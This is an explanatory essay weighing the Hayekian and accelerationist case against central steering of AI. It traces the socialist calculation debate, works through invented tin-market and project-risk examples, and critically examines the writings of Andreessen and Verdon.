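# The Hayekian case against centrally steering the evolution of AI

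## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

The Hayekian case against steering artificial intelligence (AI) is that competition should determine which AI systems succeed, because nobody can know in advance which will be good. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist who spent much of his career arguing against socialist planning. He held that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and that no authority can gather it in one place. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Accelerationists, who hold that AI development should go faster and with less central restriction, extend it to AI. They argue that government officials cannot tell which models and uses will prove worth having, while thousands of developers and millions of customers will find out by trying them.

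A critic may agree that officials know little about where AI is heading and still doubt that whatever wins a competition between AI systems will be good for the people who live with the result. That doubt grows if AI systems themselves start doing the buying, selling and hiring.

### What central steering can mean

Central steering is any attempt by one authority, or by several acting together, to direct, slow or restrict which AI systems people build, deploy or copy. That covers a wide range:

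- A full plan for research. A ministry decides which problems each laboratory works on, and hands out chips and engineers to match.
- A licence. Companies choose their own projects, but a regulator tests every large model and can refuse its release.
- A slowdown. Several governments agree that for one year no company on their territory will train a model larger than today's largest.
- A limit on copying. Companies may build and sell what they like, but no AI system may start further copies of itself unless a person approves.

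Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, draw on an older distinction from economics between command planning, where the government decides who uses which resources, and indicative planning, where the state uses influence, subsidies, grants and taxes but does not compel anyone. Real governments mix the two. According to Gmeiner and Harper, China sets broad goals at the centre, leaves much of the practical detail to local governments and firms, and has grown fast that way. They think this growth challenges some arguments against planning but not Hayek's, because people on the spot still make so many of the decisions.

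The limit on copying fits this division badly. It is compulsory, so it isn't indicative planning, but it leaves almost every decision about resources to whoever already makes it. The Hayekian argument is about what an authority has to know, which is a separate matter from how much force it uses.

Hayek was arguing against the most centralised form of steering. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he defined central planning as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan", and he described competition as planning divided among many separate persons. He did not object to a company planning its own product line. Nobody disputes that his argument applies to a ministry of AI research, but it is much harder to say whether, and how strongly, it applies to a licence or a copying limit.

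### How the argument began

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist of the generation before Hayek's, published *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He granted that citizens of a socialist state could still swap their rations, so that cigars would have a going rate in cigarettes, and that the administration might know exactly which goods people want most. But the state would have no prices for the means of production, such as machines, raw materials and half-finished goods. It would own all of them, so nobody would buy or sell them, and prices form only through trade.

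Mises's example is a railway. A new line makes it cheaper to move some goods, but building it uses iron, coal, machines and labour. In a market economy, an accountant can express the savings and the costs in money and compare them. Without prices, they have no common unit, so the central authority can still approve or reject the line but cannot work out whether it is worth building.

This is a very strong claim. The economist Joseph Salerno, in his postscript *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, insists that Mises meant "impossible" literally, and was not merely saying that socialism would run less efficiently or without decentralized knowledge. The claim is also narrow. Mises pointed out that state and municipal enterprises inside a market economy can keep proper accounts, because the private firms around them generate the prices. By the same reasoning, a government AI laboratory could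 use market prices to calculate the cost of its chips, electricity and engineers. Mises's objection mostly wouldn't apply even to a full state plan for AI research, as long as the rest of the economy kept trading.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). Economists already knew that they could write an economy's prices as the solution to a system of equations, but that the system was hopelessly large. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist whom Hayek liked to quote on this, counted 70,699 equations for an economy of only 100 people and 700 goods. (The unknowns are 70,000 quantities, one for each person and good, and 699 relative prices.) Lange thought a planning board could reach the solution without doing the algebra. As he described the method almost thirty years later, the board starts from any set of prices, raises a price when demand exceeds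 supply, and lowers it when supply exceeds demand.

Suppose the board sets a price for steel, and factories order twelve million tons while the mills offer ten. The board raises the price. Some factories switch to other materials, the mills produce more, and the gap shrinks. Factory managers treat the official prices as fixed and pick the cheapest way to produce, much as they would under capitalism. The board can therefore calculate without private ownership of the mills. Lange was grateful to Mises for forcing socialists to face the problem, and proposed a statue of him for the great hall of the Central Planning Board.

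He also claimed advantages over the real market, since incomes could be more equal and long-term investment would no longer swing with passing opinions about the future. Lange later conceded that he had simply assumed the trial and error would settle at the right prices, but added that real markets can also oscillate and sometimes may not settle.

Hayek answered in a 1940 article, later reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He admitted that the method might work if the facts stayed roughly constant. They don't, so the practical question for him was which arrangement adjusts faster and more completely to conditions that change daily and differ from place to place. Under Lange's scheme, somebody must notice a change and report it, and the board must verify the report, resolve contradictions with other reports, and then notify every manager of the new price. In a market, the people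 who notice the change can alter the price themselves. The board's prices would also be coarser, with less allowance for differences in quality, place and time. Hayek compared the scheme to an army in which no soldier may move except on orders from headquarters.

His sharpest example was one-off goods, such as ships, large buildings and much heavy machinery, which are made for a particular customer under a particular contract. These goods have no continuous market in which a board could watch for a surplus or a shortage, so it would have to examine the estimates of every possible supplier and buyer in each case. The board would either take very long to do this or approve the figures without properly checking them. A new frontier AI model is arguably closer to a ship than to a ton of steel, so the point has some force against an authority that wants to judge such projects one by one.

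In a 1935 essay in the same book, Hayek had argued that an authority handing out capital can judge applicants only by their promises and past results, and can't easily tell a bad gamble from a good one that happened to fail. He expected it to favour safe projects over risky ones and so lose the benefit of trying new methods.

By 1945 Hayek had shifted his main argument from calculation to knowledge. He argued that even a perfect calculator would lack the inputs it needed, because the relevant facts exist only as scattered and partly contradictory pieces of knowledge in individual people's heads. Scholars disagree about how much of a change this was. Kirzner, an economist of the same Austrian school, reports the view of Don Lavoie, a historian of the debate, that Mises and Hayek never retreated and only stated their original case more clearly. Gmeiner and Harper describe a real split among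 later economists. Leland Yeager thought a planned economy would be possible if someone could centralize the knowledge. Salerno disagreed, arguing that without private property people could not act freely and the plan would not reproduce the results of a free market.

Accelerationists have to rely on Hayek's argument rather than Mises's. Mises's applies only to an economy without markets for producer goods, and licensing AI models or agreeing to slow down would not abolish those markets. Hayek's knowledge problem can arise wherever an authority's decision depends on facts that other people hold, even where market prices exist.

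### Spontaneous order, selection and agents

The planners wanted to replace what Hayek called a spontaneous order, a stable pattern that arises from many people following rules, without anyone having designed it. Language is the usual example. People tried to make themselves understood, and some of the sounds they used caught on. An Econlib essay defines spontaneous order by the absence of any coordinator. A committee's decision therefore does not count, even if no member wanted it, because the committee had a procedure for reaching it. Corporations can be parts of a spontaneous order even though their managers plan each one from the top, and so can AI laboratories.

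The term "spontaneous order" describes how a pattern arose and leaves open whether the pattern is good. The essay favours markets but acknowledges that people dispute how far such orders are optimal. Its case for markets depends on conditions such as enforceable property rights, freedom of contract, the rule of law and a moral code that supports them.

Selection is the process by which some variants spread and others disappear because they differ in how well they survive or get copied. A variant's fitness is how fast it spreads relative to others, whatever the reason. Suppose one customer-service program keeps subscribers by solving their problems and another keeps them by making the cancellation page hard to find. If companies copy both at the same rate, the two programs have the same fitness.

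An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, and it may trade or hire on someone's behalf. A programmer can give an agent a bug to fix, and it will read the code, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail. An agent can also compare offers and place an order. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Both terms come from economics. Gogoll (2026) explains in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that the standard case there is a principal who delegates a task to someone whose actions the principal cannot fully monitor, as shareholders do with managers. A principal who has an AI agent do the shopping is in a similar position.

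### Three separate claims

The Hayekian case against steering AI combines three claims that people often assert together. The ignorance claim is that planners lack the knowledge to choose well. The discovery claim is that competition finds that knowledge. The welfare claim is that what competition selects is good for people. Human welfare here means how well people's lives go, which may differ from what they buy or click on.

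The first two claims can be true while the last is false. For example, no planner could have worked out which slot machine keeps gamblers playing longest, and competition among manufacturers finds it, but the gamblers end up poorer.

The discovery claim also doesn't follow from the ignorance claim. If nobody knows which AI systems will be useful, then the competing companies don't know either. They have to try things, and the failures have to be noticed and ended. Gmeiner and Harper note that around 40 percent of new consumer products fail, and that only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They credit markets with correcting waste quickly, not with avoiding it. In his 1935 essay, Hayek likewise asked whether progress is not worth its waste "if on the whole gains exceed losses". That condition is usually safe to assume for consumer products, because a failed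 product costs its maker some money and is then withdrawn, but whether it holds for AI is part of the dispute.

Some doubts about the welfare claim come from the debate's founders. Mises observed that a man who calculates the profit on a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except perhaps as lost tourist traffic. He counted health, happiness and honour among the other things that prices leave out. This did not worry him, because he thought people could weigh such goods directly once they saw clearly how much they valued them. That answer works best when the person deciding knows what would be lost. Gogoll describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but who thinks of this as a technical trade-off with no bearing on privacy. Gogoll argues that this kind of knowledge is as dispersed as the knowledge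 Hayek described, but that no mechanism like the price system brings it together. If that is right, the knowledge problem affects markets as well as government ministries wherever the missing knowledge is about harm.

Lange raised a different doubt, arguing that investment creates new wants. In his example, the television industry created the demand for television sets. When a product shapes what its buyers want, their continued buying is weaker evidence that it serves them.

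None of this shows that an authority would do better. The ignorance claim may be true even if the welfare claim is false, in which case competition picks some bad systems and the regulator can't tell which ones they are. The Econlib essay also defends markets without relying on the welfare claim, arguing that spontaneous orders are better than constructed ones insofar as they respect individual liberty, whether or not they are optimal. A person may find this argument about freedom persuasive without holding any particular view on what planners know.

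## How competition uses and creates knowledge that no planner has

Hayek argues for the ignorance claim and the discovery claim mainly in two texts. His 1945 essay explains how a market uses knowledge that people already have. His 1968 lecture makes the stronger argument that competition uncovers facts nobody knew before.

### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek conceded that a committee of well-chosen experts may well command the best scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, although someone must still choose the experts. He thought economists were overlooking another kind of knowledge, that of the particular circumstances of time and place. Someone knows that a machine stands idle part of the week, that a colleague could do a harder job, or that a warehouse holds enough spare stock to bridge an interruption in supply. Hayek's examples of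 people who live entirely on such knowledge include the shipper who fills half-empty tramp steamers and the arbitrageur who buys a commodity where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive. What they know goes out of date quickly, but Hayek held that it is as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques.

AI involves both general knowledge and knowledge of particular circumstances. How to train a large model is mostly general knowledge, and a government could hire people who have it. But the night staff of some hospital may spend two hours retyping discharge notes that an existing model could draft, and probably only they and their manager know this. Hayek's 1945 argument is therefore stronger against an authority that wants to choose what AI is used for than against one that asks a technical question about a model, such as whether it can help someone make a poison.

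Hayek argued that people could report what they know to a central authority only as statistics, which statisticians compile by ignoring differences between things. Suppose a ministry's table lists 40,000 AI chips in one region. That total combines new and old chips, chips in buildings with and without spare electricity, and chips that are free next month with those booked until autumn. A developer deciding where to train a model next month needs to know these differences.

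In Hayek's view, economic problems arise only from change, and statistical totals also hide much of it. He thought an industry's output could stay steady from one month to the next only because managers make adjustments every day, such as turning to another supplier as soon as one fails to deliver. A planner who sees only the totals could mistake this steadiness for a sign that the industry needs few decisions.

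### What a price carries

Leaving decisions to the people on the spot solves only part of the problem. A factory manager may know her own machines thoroughly but almost nothing about the distant events that affect what she should do. Hayek argued that she needs to know only how much harder or easier it has become to get the things she uses, compared with the other things she could use, and that she can see this from their prices.

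In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply disappears. It doesn't matter to tin users which happened, because either way they should use less. The price rises, some of them switch to substitutes, the substitutes become more expensive, and the adjustment spreads through the economy even though hardly anyone involved knows what started it.

Hayek gave no numbers, but invented ones can show what a planner would have to find out. Suppose five firms each use 20 tons of tin a year, and the most each would pay for a ton depends on what it makes.

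| Firm | Most it would pay per ton | Tons it buys at $15 | Tons under an equal cut of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | $50 | 20 | 16 |
| Bearing maker | $40 | 20 | 16 |
| Cannery | $30 | 20 | 16 |
| Pewter workshop | $20 | 20 | 16 |
| Toy-soldier maker | $10 | 0 | 16 |
| Worth of the tin to its users | | $2,800 | $2,400 |

At first 100 tons reach the market each year, tin sells at $5, and all five firms buy. The tin is worth $3,000 to them in total. Then a mine closes and supply falls to 80 tons. At $5 the firms still want 100 tons, so those who go short offer more. The toy maker gives up once the price passes $10, while the pewter workshop would stay in up to $20. The price therefore settles somewhere between $10 and $20, say at $15, and the tin goes to the four firms that would pay most for it. The loss is $200, the smallest possible. (In a real firm some uses of tin matter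 more than others, so each firm would drop its least valuable uses, but the reasoning is the same.)

A planner who cuts each of the five firms' tin by a fifth loses $600. To match the market, the planner has to obtain each firm's private value for tin and find the lowest. Every firm has a reason to overstate its value, because the firm that reports the lowest value loses its tin and a firm is not charged for overstating on a form. The toy maker can write "$45" on the form. To keep its tin in the market, it would have to pay $15 for something worth $10 to it, and would lose $100 a year.

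The planner could instead auction the 80 tons. This would work without any firm having to reveal what it would really pay, but the planner would then be relying on a price. So the example is a stronger argument against rationing by questionnaire than against government limits on tin in general. An authority with a good reason to hold the total at 80 tons could set the limit and let the auction allocate the metal, though it would still have to know that 80 was the right number.

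The temptation to lie adds to Hayek's argument, but he did not depend on it. *Hayek's Epistemic Liberalism* (Boettke 2017) explains that the market socialists of the 1930s dismissed worries about people's motives as mere psychology. Hayek therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that planners and workers would all serve the public interest, and argued that planning would still fail for lack of knowledge. Even an honest firm may be unable to fill in the form. Timothy Taylor, who edits the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, says that many users of tin learn how they would react to a higher price only after it has arrived, by trial and error (quoted in Uneasy Money's *The Understanding and Misunderstanding of Imperfect Information*).

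A later commentary, *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, adds that a price both signals scarcity and gives people a motive to act on it. A ministry could ask every factory to save tin and explain why, but a manager who ignored the request would lose nothing.

Hayek did not think the adjustment was perfect, and he noted that prices work less well the more rigid they are. He was impressed that tens of thousands of people, whom months of investigation could not have identified, "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order.

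### Facts that nobody had before

The table takes the five values as fixed. Suppose the cannery could line its cans with a lacquer for an extra $8 per ton of tin saved. Nobody at the cannery had a reason to look for one when tin cost $5, but at $15 somebody looks, and the cannery stops buying tin. The price drops to between $8 and $10, and the toy maker resumes production. The loss is now $160 instead of $200. A planner with a complete and truthful list of the original values would have stopped the toy maker's tin supply without finding the lacquer, because it wasn't on the list.

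Hayek discussed discoveries of this kind in a 1968 lecture at Kiel, which appeared in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that it would be absurd to hold a race, an examination or a poetry competition if everyone knew in advance who would win. Likewise, if we really knew all the facts that economists treat as given, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to them, so its only justification is that we don't know them.

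Economists usually begin with a fixed quantity of scarce goods and ask how best to allocate them. Hayek objected that people first have to discover, through competition, which things are scarce, how valuable they are, and even which things are goods at all. Companies developed graphics chips to draw video games, for example, and the chips later turned out to suit the training of neural networks. Nobody listing a country's AI resources in 2000 would have counted them. The early results of competition also show people where to look next, since a high price is a reason to search for more of something or for a way to do without it.

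On this account, people couldn't report much of the relevant knowledge to a government agency. It is often an ability to spot certain conditions, which people can use only once they learn from the market what others want and how urgently. This problem goes deeper than the loss of detail in statistics, which better forms and faster reporting might partly fix. Even if the cannery had answered every question truthfully, the planner would still not have heard of the lacquer.

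Israel Kirzner made the same distinction between calculation and knowledge. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2022), he wrote that planning would be "merely" a matter of computation if someone already had all the relevant information. Whether better computers could also help find that information is a separate question.

Hayek thought "perfect competition" was a bad name for the textbook model, because the model assumes that everybody already knows everything relevant, which leaves nothing to compete about. He had made the same argument in a 1946 lecture, *The Meaning of Competition*, where he defended competition in the ordinary sense against the view that the government should step in wherever competition is "imperfect".

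The 1968 lecture supports competition in AI less clearly than accelerationists might like. Hayek distinguished the market from science. Scientists look for general facts, which stay true and so have plenty of time to prove useful, while competition mostly uncovers temporary circumstances. He also explicitly set aside the question of what competition contributes to technological progress. Research on how to build more capable models is closer to science in his sense, so the lecture supports competition among the uses of AI more directly than it supports a race to train the largest model.

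But Hayek also held that competition matters most where most remains unknown. He was writing about poor countries. He found it incredible that anyone could determine in advance the future structure of a society that had yet to find out what productive forces it possessed, and he thought such a society depended on a few people who were free to try new methods that the majority might want to stop. An accelerationist can put the AI industry in place of the poor country without much strain. Hayek added that competition makes others imitate those who succeed, and he called this an impersonal coercion that changes behaviour in ways no command could. He counted it as a benefit, which it is as long as people have to copy improvements. (The economist Ulrich Witt later wrote a reappraisal of Hayek under the title *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013).)

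### Profit, loss and alertness

In a market, profit and loss spread successes and end failures. In Boettke's summary of Hayek, the prospect of profit alerts people to opportunities, relative prices guide their decisions, and losses discipline them when they are wrong.

Suppose a company spends $60,000 a month on renting computers and $40,000 on staff, and earns $90,000 from parents who pay for its AI tutoring service. The computers and staff cost $100,000 because other businesses would pay about that much for them. The $10,000 loss is a sign that these resources would be worth more elsewhere, at least judging by what buyers will pay. The company must change something or eventually close, even if nobody works out what went wrong. If it earned $120,000 instead, rivals would notice, hire similar engineers, and undercut its price until most of the extra profit was gone.

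Hayek called this negative feedback, the engineer's term for a process in which a deviation triggers its own correction, as when a thermostat switches off the heating because a room is too warm. He credited Adam Smith with seeing the idea long before engineers did. People's plans come to fit together because the plans that don't fit disappoint those who made them. On this view, prices matter mainly because they show people what to work on, and only secondarily because they make people work harder. Incomes therefore have to change for reasons unrelated to merit, as when a translator who has done nothing wrong loses her customers to a computer program. Hayek accepted this, and argued that a general policy of protecting people from such losses would destroy the adjustment on which average income depends.

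Governments also learn, but Boettke points out that they learn through votes, campaign contributions, bureaucracies and budgets, so they learn different things. A ministry that offered the tutoring service for free would know what the service cost but not what parents would have paid for it, and it could go years without finding out whether the service was worth having.

Losses can end a bad project, but they don't explain why anyone notices a good one, which was Kirzner's subject. *Creativity and/or Alertness* (1999) describes markets as full of past errors. Some traders were too optimistic, held out for a price nobody would pay, and were left with unsold goods. Others were too pessimistic and paid more than they needed to because they didn't know the same good was cheaper elsewhere. This second kind of error leaves the same good selling at two prices. If tin costs $12 a ton in one port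 and $18 in another, and shipping costs $2 a ton, a dealer who notices can make $4 a ton. Her purchases raise the lower price and her sales reduce the higher one, until the gap equals the cost of shipping. Buyers in each port then face prices that reflect conditions in the other, even though she never set out to inform anyone.

Kirzner (1997) calls this noticing alertness and distinguishes it from deliberate search. A buyer who calls five suppliers for the best quote is searching. She knows what information she lacks, and she can judge when another call isn't worth the trouble. An alert entrepreneur notices an opportunity that nobody suspected, so nobody could have budgeted for finding it. If Kirzner is right, an authority could not close the gap just by spending more on research, because it would have to know what to look for.

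Kirzner's entrepreneur corrects mistakes that others have already made, whereas Joseph Schumpeter's better-known entrepreneur disrupts a settled economy with a new product or method. Kirzner later extended his idea to production over time. Someone who rents a data centre today because she expects an AI service to sell for more than its costs in two years has also noticed a price gap, between inputs now and output later. She needs boldness and imagination that the tin dealer does not, but Kirzner insists that the underlying role is the same.

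One contributor to Liberty Fund's online debate *What Did Kirzner Accomplish?* (Liberty Matters, 2017) objects that Kirzner asserts that markets adjust but has no theory of how they do. This is a serious omission for anyone who relies on competition to correct errors. The tin dealer narrowed a gap between prices, but a trader can also make money by driving a price further from where it ought to be.

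### What Hayek concedes

Hayek acknowledged that his theory cannot predict particular outcomes. He said that competition is valuable only because, and only to the extent that, its results are unpredictable, and that its benefits come partly from frustrating people's intentions. It improves the prospects of unspecified people without guaranteeing any particular person a gain. He compared it to a game of skill and luck whose rules increase the total winnings but leave each player's share partly to chance. He also admitted that discovery by competition uses a great deal of resources.

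We also can't test the theory in the cases where it matters. Measuring how well competition uncovers facts would require a list of the undiscovered facts, and anyone who had that list would not need the competition. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and Hayek thought the history of civilization decisively favoured competition. He pointed out that we likewise trust the methods of science because they have done better than the alternatives. The comparison is strong evidence against a fully planned economy, but much weaker evidence about a market economy that requires one more licence. For AI there is hardly any record to compare, because the industry is young and its largest companies sell across many countries.

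Hayek asked critics to judge the market "from the bottom up", against what other available methods could achieve rather than against an unattainable ideal. One alternative he named was letting only producers approved by the authorities make a good, which is close to licensing AI models. He was confident that competition would do better, but his test was how hard it is, under effective competition, to find a way to offer consumers something better or cheaper. This test doesn't measure harm to third parties, which a regulator may be trying to prevent by licensing AI models.

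Hayek disliked calling the market an economy, because an economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a firm, has somebody in charge who directs its resources according to a single ranking of goals. He called the market order a catallaxy instead. In a firm, managers can base decisions only on what they themselves know, and everyone has to serve the same goals. A catallaxy can use the knowledge of all its participants and serves their various goals, even when those goals conflict.

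Without a common ranking, though, nobody can add up the results and call the sum a maximum. Hayek admitted that the market does not generally satisfy the needs most people consider more important before the less important ones. The $2,800 in the tin example is a sum of what firms would pay, and he would not have accepted it as the value of the outcome to society. If the fifth firm had been making cheap food tins for a famine charity, the price would still have pushed it out. Hayek claimed that a catallaxy gives any randomly chosen person good prospects of pursuing her own goals. That is a claim about participants, so its appeal depends on who takes part and with what resources.

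In his 1945 essay, Hayek wrote that people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it. He later developed a theory of how such rules evolve. In the essay, he said the most anyone could say for the price system was that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features even its fiercest critics value, above all people's freedom to choose their own pursuits and so to use what they know.

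### Whether the argument proves laissez-faire

A reader could accept nearly all of this and still want a good deal of regulation, as Bowles, Kirman and Sethi (2017) do in *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm*. They admire Hayek's view of the market as a procedure for processing information, and think it has become more relevant as algorithms set prices and place orders. But they deny that laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets largely unregulated, follows from it.

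Their main argument, in the short version they wrote for the economics site VoxEU, uses Hayek's insight against him. Because prices carry information, people try to infer what others know from them. In the example of the five tin firms, before anyone thought of lacquer, a dealer sees the price go from $5 to $15 and infers that someone well informed expects more mines to close. She buys 20 tons to store. Only 60 tons remain for users, so the price passes $20 and the pewter workshop drops out. The rise seems to confirm her guess, and more dealers start buying. Each dealer is acting sensibly on what the price seems to show. If more mines do close, the stored tin will be very useful. If they don't, the tin will have sat in a warehouse while the workshop stood idle, and the price will collapse when the dealers sell.

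Bowles and his co-authors argue that Hayek implicitly assumed such profit-seeking would be stabilizing on average. Economists have since modelled many cases in which it isn't. Where traders have borrowed heavily, a small piece of bad news can force them to sell, which lowers prices and forces others to sell. The damage spreads to factories and shops because the prices of shares and other assets affect what people produce and consume. On this reading, how well the market algorithm performs depends on conditions that laws can change, such as how much traders may borrow.

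They also argue that Hayek favoured minimal government in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) because he saw collectivist systems as a threat to liberty, not because his economics had shown that unregulated markets work better. Bowles told the Santa Fe Institute that the choice is not between Stalin's planning and laissez-faire. He cites the Nordic countries, which adopted the kinds of policy Hayek opposed and are free and economically dynamic.

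*Defeating Hayek* (2017), a Hayekian reply in Liberty Fund's Liberty Matters debates, concedes that Hayek's account of markets does not necessarily imply laissez-faire, and that real markets are prone to the troubles Bowles and his co-authors describe. But it accuses them of the nirvana fallacy, rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an imaginary perfect one. Hayek's claim was comparative, so defeating it would require showing that other institutions are better at avoiding crises, and that politicians are more likely than market participants to design the rules that would help. The essay also doubts the Nordic example, since the World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked Denmark and Norway above the United States.

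It is fair to ask critics of markets to compare them with the alternatives, but defenders of markets should make the same comparison. The failures of Soviet planning don't show that a particular rule would do worse than no rule. The essay accepts that a critic could win by showing that nonmarket institutions can predictably do a better job "in some definite sphere". That is much easier to show than that planning is better in general, and it is all a critic needs to argue for limiting a specific use of AI.

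The economist David Glasner, who writes the blog Uneasy Money, agrees with Bowles and his co-authors that prices can mislead, but he denies that Hayek's political philosophy ruled out regulation. Hayek cared less about the size of government than about the form of its laws, which should be general, should not be arbitrary, and should not aim at particular results such as a chosen distribution of income. By that standard a government may in principle tax pollution, restrain reckless banks or guarantee everyone a minimum income, and whether it should do so depends on the costs and benefits. A rule that no AI system may start copies of itself without a person's approval meets the standard. A licence meets it only if the regulator publishes its tests in advance and applies them to every developer alike. Letting an official approve or refuse each model according to how promising it looks would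 not meet it, and would also require the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought no official could have.

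## The accelerationist argument for leaving AI to competition

By Glasner's standard, a Hayekian can accept a good deal of AI regulation as long as the rules are general. Accelerationists start from the same idea about scattered knowledge but want hardly any regulation. Two texts contain most of their reasoning. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord, is a list of points meant to explain the theory behind e/acc, or effective accelerationism. Forbes later revealed that Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist whose company, Extropic, develops AI chips. The better-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Hayek, Mises, Kirzner and Beff Jezos.

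Both texts consist mostly of assertions, so a reader has to assemble the argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. The people who build, sell and use AI systems hold the information about which ones are worth having, and no central authority can gather it.
2. An authority that intervenes anyway has to rely on a crude model of a very complex system. It will often be wrong, and everyone under it will suffer from its errors.
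3. Central control also reduces variety, because a uniform system is easier to control.
4. Competition keeps many different attempts going, and buyers end the bad ones by refusing to pay.
5. The ideas and products that survive are the better ones.
6. So AI will turn out better if authorities leave it to competition.

Premises 1 and 2 amount to the ignorance claim, 3 and 4 to the discovery claim, and 5 is the welfare claim.

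Andreessen states the first premise more strongly than Hayek did. He writes that all actual information is "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer, and that the centre "knows nothing". Hayek granted that a committee of experts might command the best scientific knowledge. Hayek's weaker version is enough for questions such as which AI products hospitals or schools should buy. Andreessen's version would also mean that a government laboratory couldn't find out whether a model helps people make weapons, and there is no good reason to believe that.

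The second premise comes from Verdon and bayeslord. They argue that officials use "low-order" models, a term from mathematics for approximations that keep only the simplest effects. A first-order model is a straight line, so if a government halves the computing power that companies may use for training, the model predicts half the progress. It leaves out how companies might respond, such as by finding training methods that need less computing power or by moving abroad. They also argue that officials see only part of the system, that reports lose accuracy on their way up the hierarchy, and that if the people at the top are corrupt, nothing below them works properly.

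Verdon and bayeslord think this problem would remain even under total surveillance, because the authority would still have to reason with models simple enough for people to understand, and they consider society too chaotic for such models. They go beyond Hayek's 1945 argument that a planner lacks facts, adding that the planner would also lack a usable theory.

Large companies have the same troubles, since their executives also see only part of what goes on and also simplify. Accelerationists answer with premise 4. Andreessen writes that when buyers fail to show up, a seller either learns and changes or leaves the market. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon added that governments face much less of this pressure. Dysfunctional companies fail, he said, but letting a country fail the same way would devastate its people. He concluded that governments adapt slowest and arguably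 make the worst policy. This is a fair point about mistakes that hurt the company that makes them, but it is much less persuasive about mistakes that hurt other people, because buyers may never notice those.

### Keeping exploration alive

Verdon's main contribution is his defence of variety, which he usually calls variance. He and bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that links the variance in fitness to how fast average fitness rises. In the interview with Hsu, Verdon instead used computer science's distinction between exploitation, which means using the best method found so far, and exploration, which means trying others that may well be worse. He accused people who want to slow AI of suppressing variance so they can feel in control, which would stop society from exploring.

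Verdon described free markets as many walkers in a landscape of ideas. If height stands for how good an idea is, one walker who always goes uphill may get stuck on a small hill, while a hundred who start from different places have a better chance of finding the mountain. He argued that a central authority, however intelligent, takes only a limited number of samples of its environment.

Suppose 20 laboratories each try a different way of running AI on far less electricity, and each way has a 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent (one minus 0.9 to the twentieth power). An authority that picks a single method has a 10 percent chance, even if its staff are as good as anyone in the laboratories. It could fund all 20, but then it would have to keep paying for projects that its own experts expect to fail, and Hayek doubted that authorities would do that.

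Hsu objected that people who worry about AI would accept as much variance as they can get, provided that someone keeps the risk of disaster as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible because disruptive innovations also come from the extremes of the distribution, and cutting those off would freeze the current system in place.

Suppose each of the 20 projects also has a one in a hundred chance of seriously harming people outside the laboratory. The chance of at least one such harm is then about 18 percent, and running more projects makes both successes and harms more likely. If a regulator stops two projects, the chance of a success falls only from 88 to 85 percent. The danger hardly falls either if the regulator can't tell which projects are dangerous. But if a test can pick out two projects that account for most of the danger, stopping them is well worth the small loss in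 the chance of success. Verdon's reply therefore depends on nobody being able to recognize dangerous projects beforehand. That is a claim about particular technologies and tests, which neither Fisher's theorem nor Hayek's argument can establish.

### Whom the market serves

Up to this point the two texts largely agree. They part over premise 5, because their authors disagree about what "better" means.

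Andreessen argues that the combination of technology and markets, which he calls the techno-capital machine, "works for us" by making people better off. Buyers and sellers trade only if both benefit, competition lowers prices, and lower prices act like a raise for everyone who buys anything. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the economic value it creates, with the rest going to society. Nordhaus's finding is evidence about how people shared the gains from past inventions, but it doesn't show that the next invention will bring a net gain or that nobody outside the trade will bear a loss.

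Verdon and bayeslord measure success by the growth of civilization and intelligence. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can arrange itself to capture energy and copy itself. In their account, evolution is a special case of this process, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever companies and states help civilization grow. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". So if machines carried civilization to other planets and humans died out, that could still count as progress by their measure.

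Verdon doesn't advocate that outcome. He told Hsu that he wants humans and machines to live in symbiosis, and he expects AI to give people longer, healthier lives. But he also called captured energy a much better measure of progress than pleasure and pain, and said that suffering isn't objective from the standpoint of physics. When Hsu summarized the e/acc goal as controlling ever more energy, in contrast to human happiness, Verdon agreed.

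Verdon rejects pleasure as a goal partly because it leads to slot machines and TikTok. But companies discovered those products while competing for customers, without orders from any authority, so if they are bad, premise 5 has exceptions even on his own view.

Hayek's argument fits Andreessen's version better than Verdon's. A catallaxy serves the various aims of its participants, and Hayek denied that anyone can add up the results and call the sum a maximum. Verdon, by contrast, does have a measure to maximize. He advises young people to find out how they can best help civilization climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by energy use. If many people would rather work less, or have humans keep certain jobs, Hayek's market lets them pursue those aims if they pay for them, but their choice is simply a loss on the Kardashev scale.

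An e/acc supporter can answer that nobody proposes to force the measure on anyone, and that free people simply tend to produce growth. That may be true, but then Hayek's reasoning supports their freedom rather than the measure. It gives no reason to welcome growth that comes at the participants' expense.

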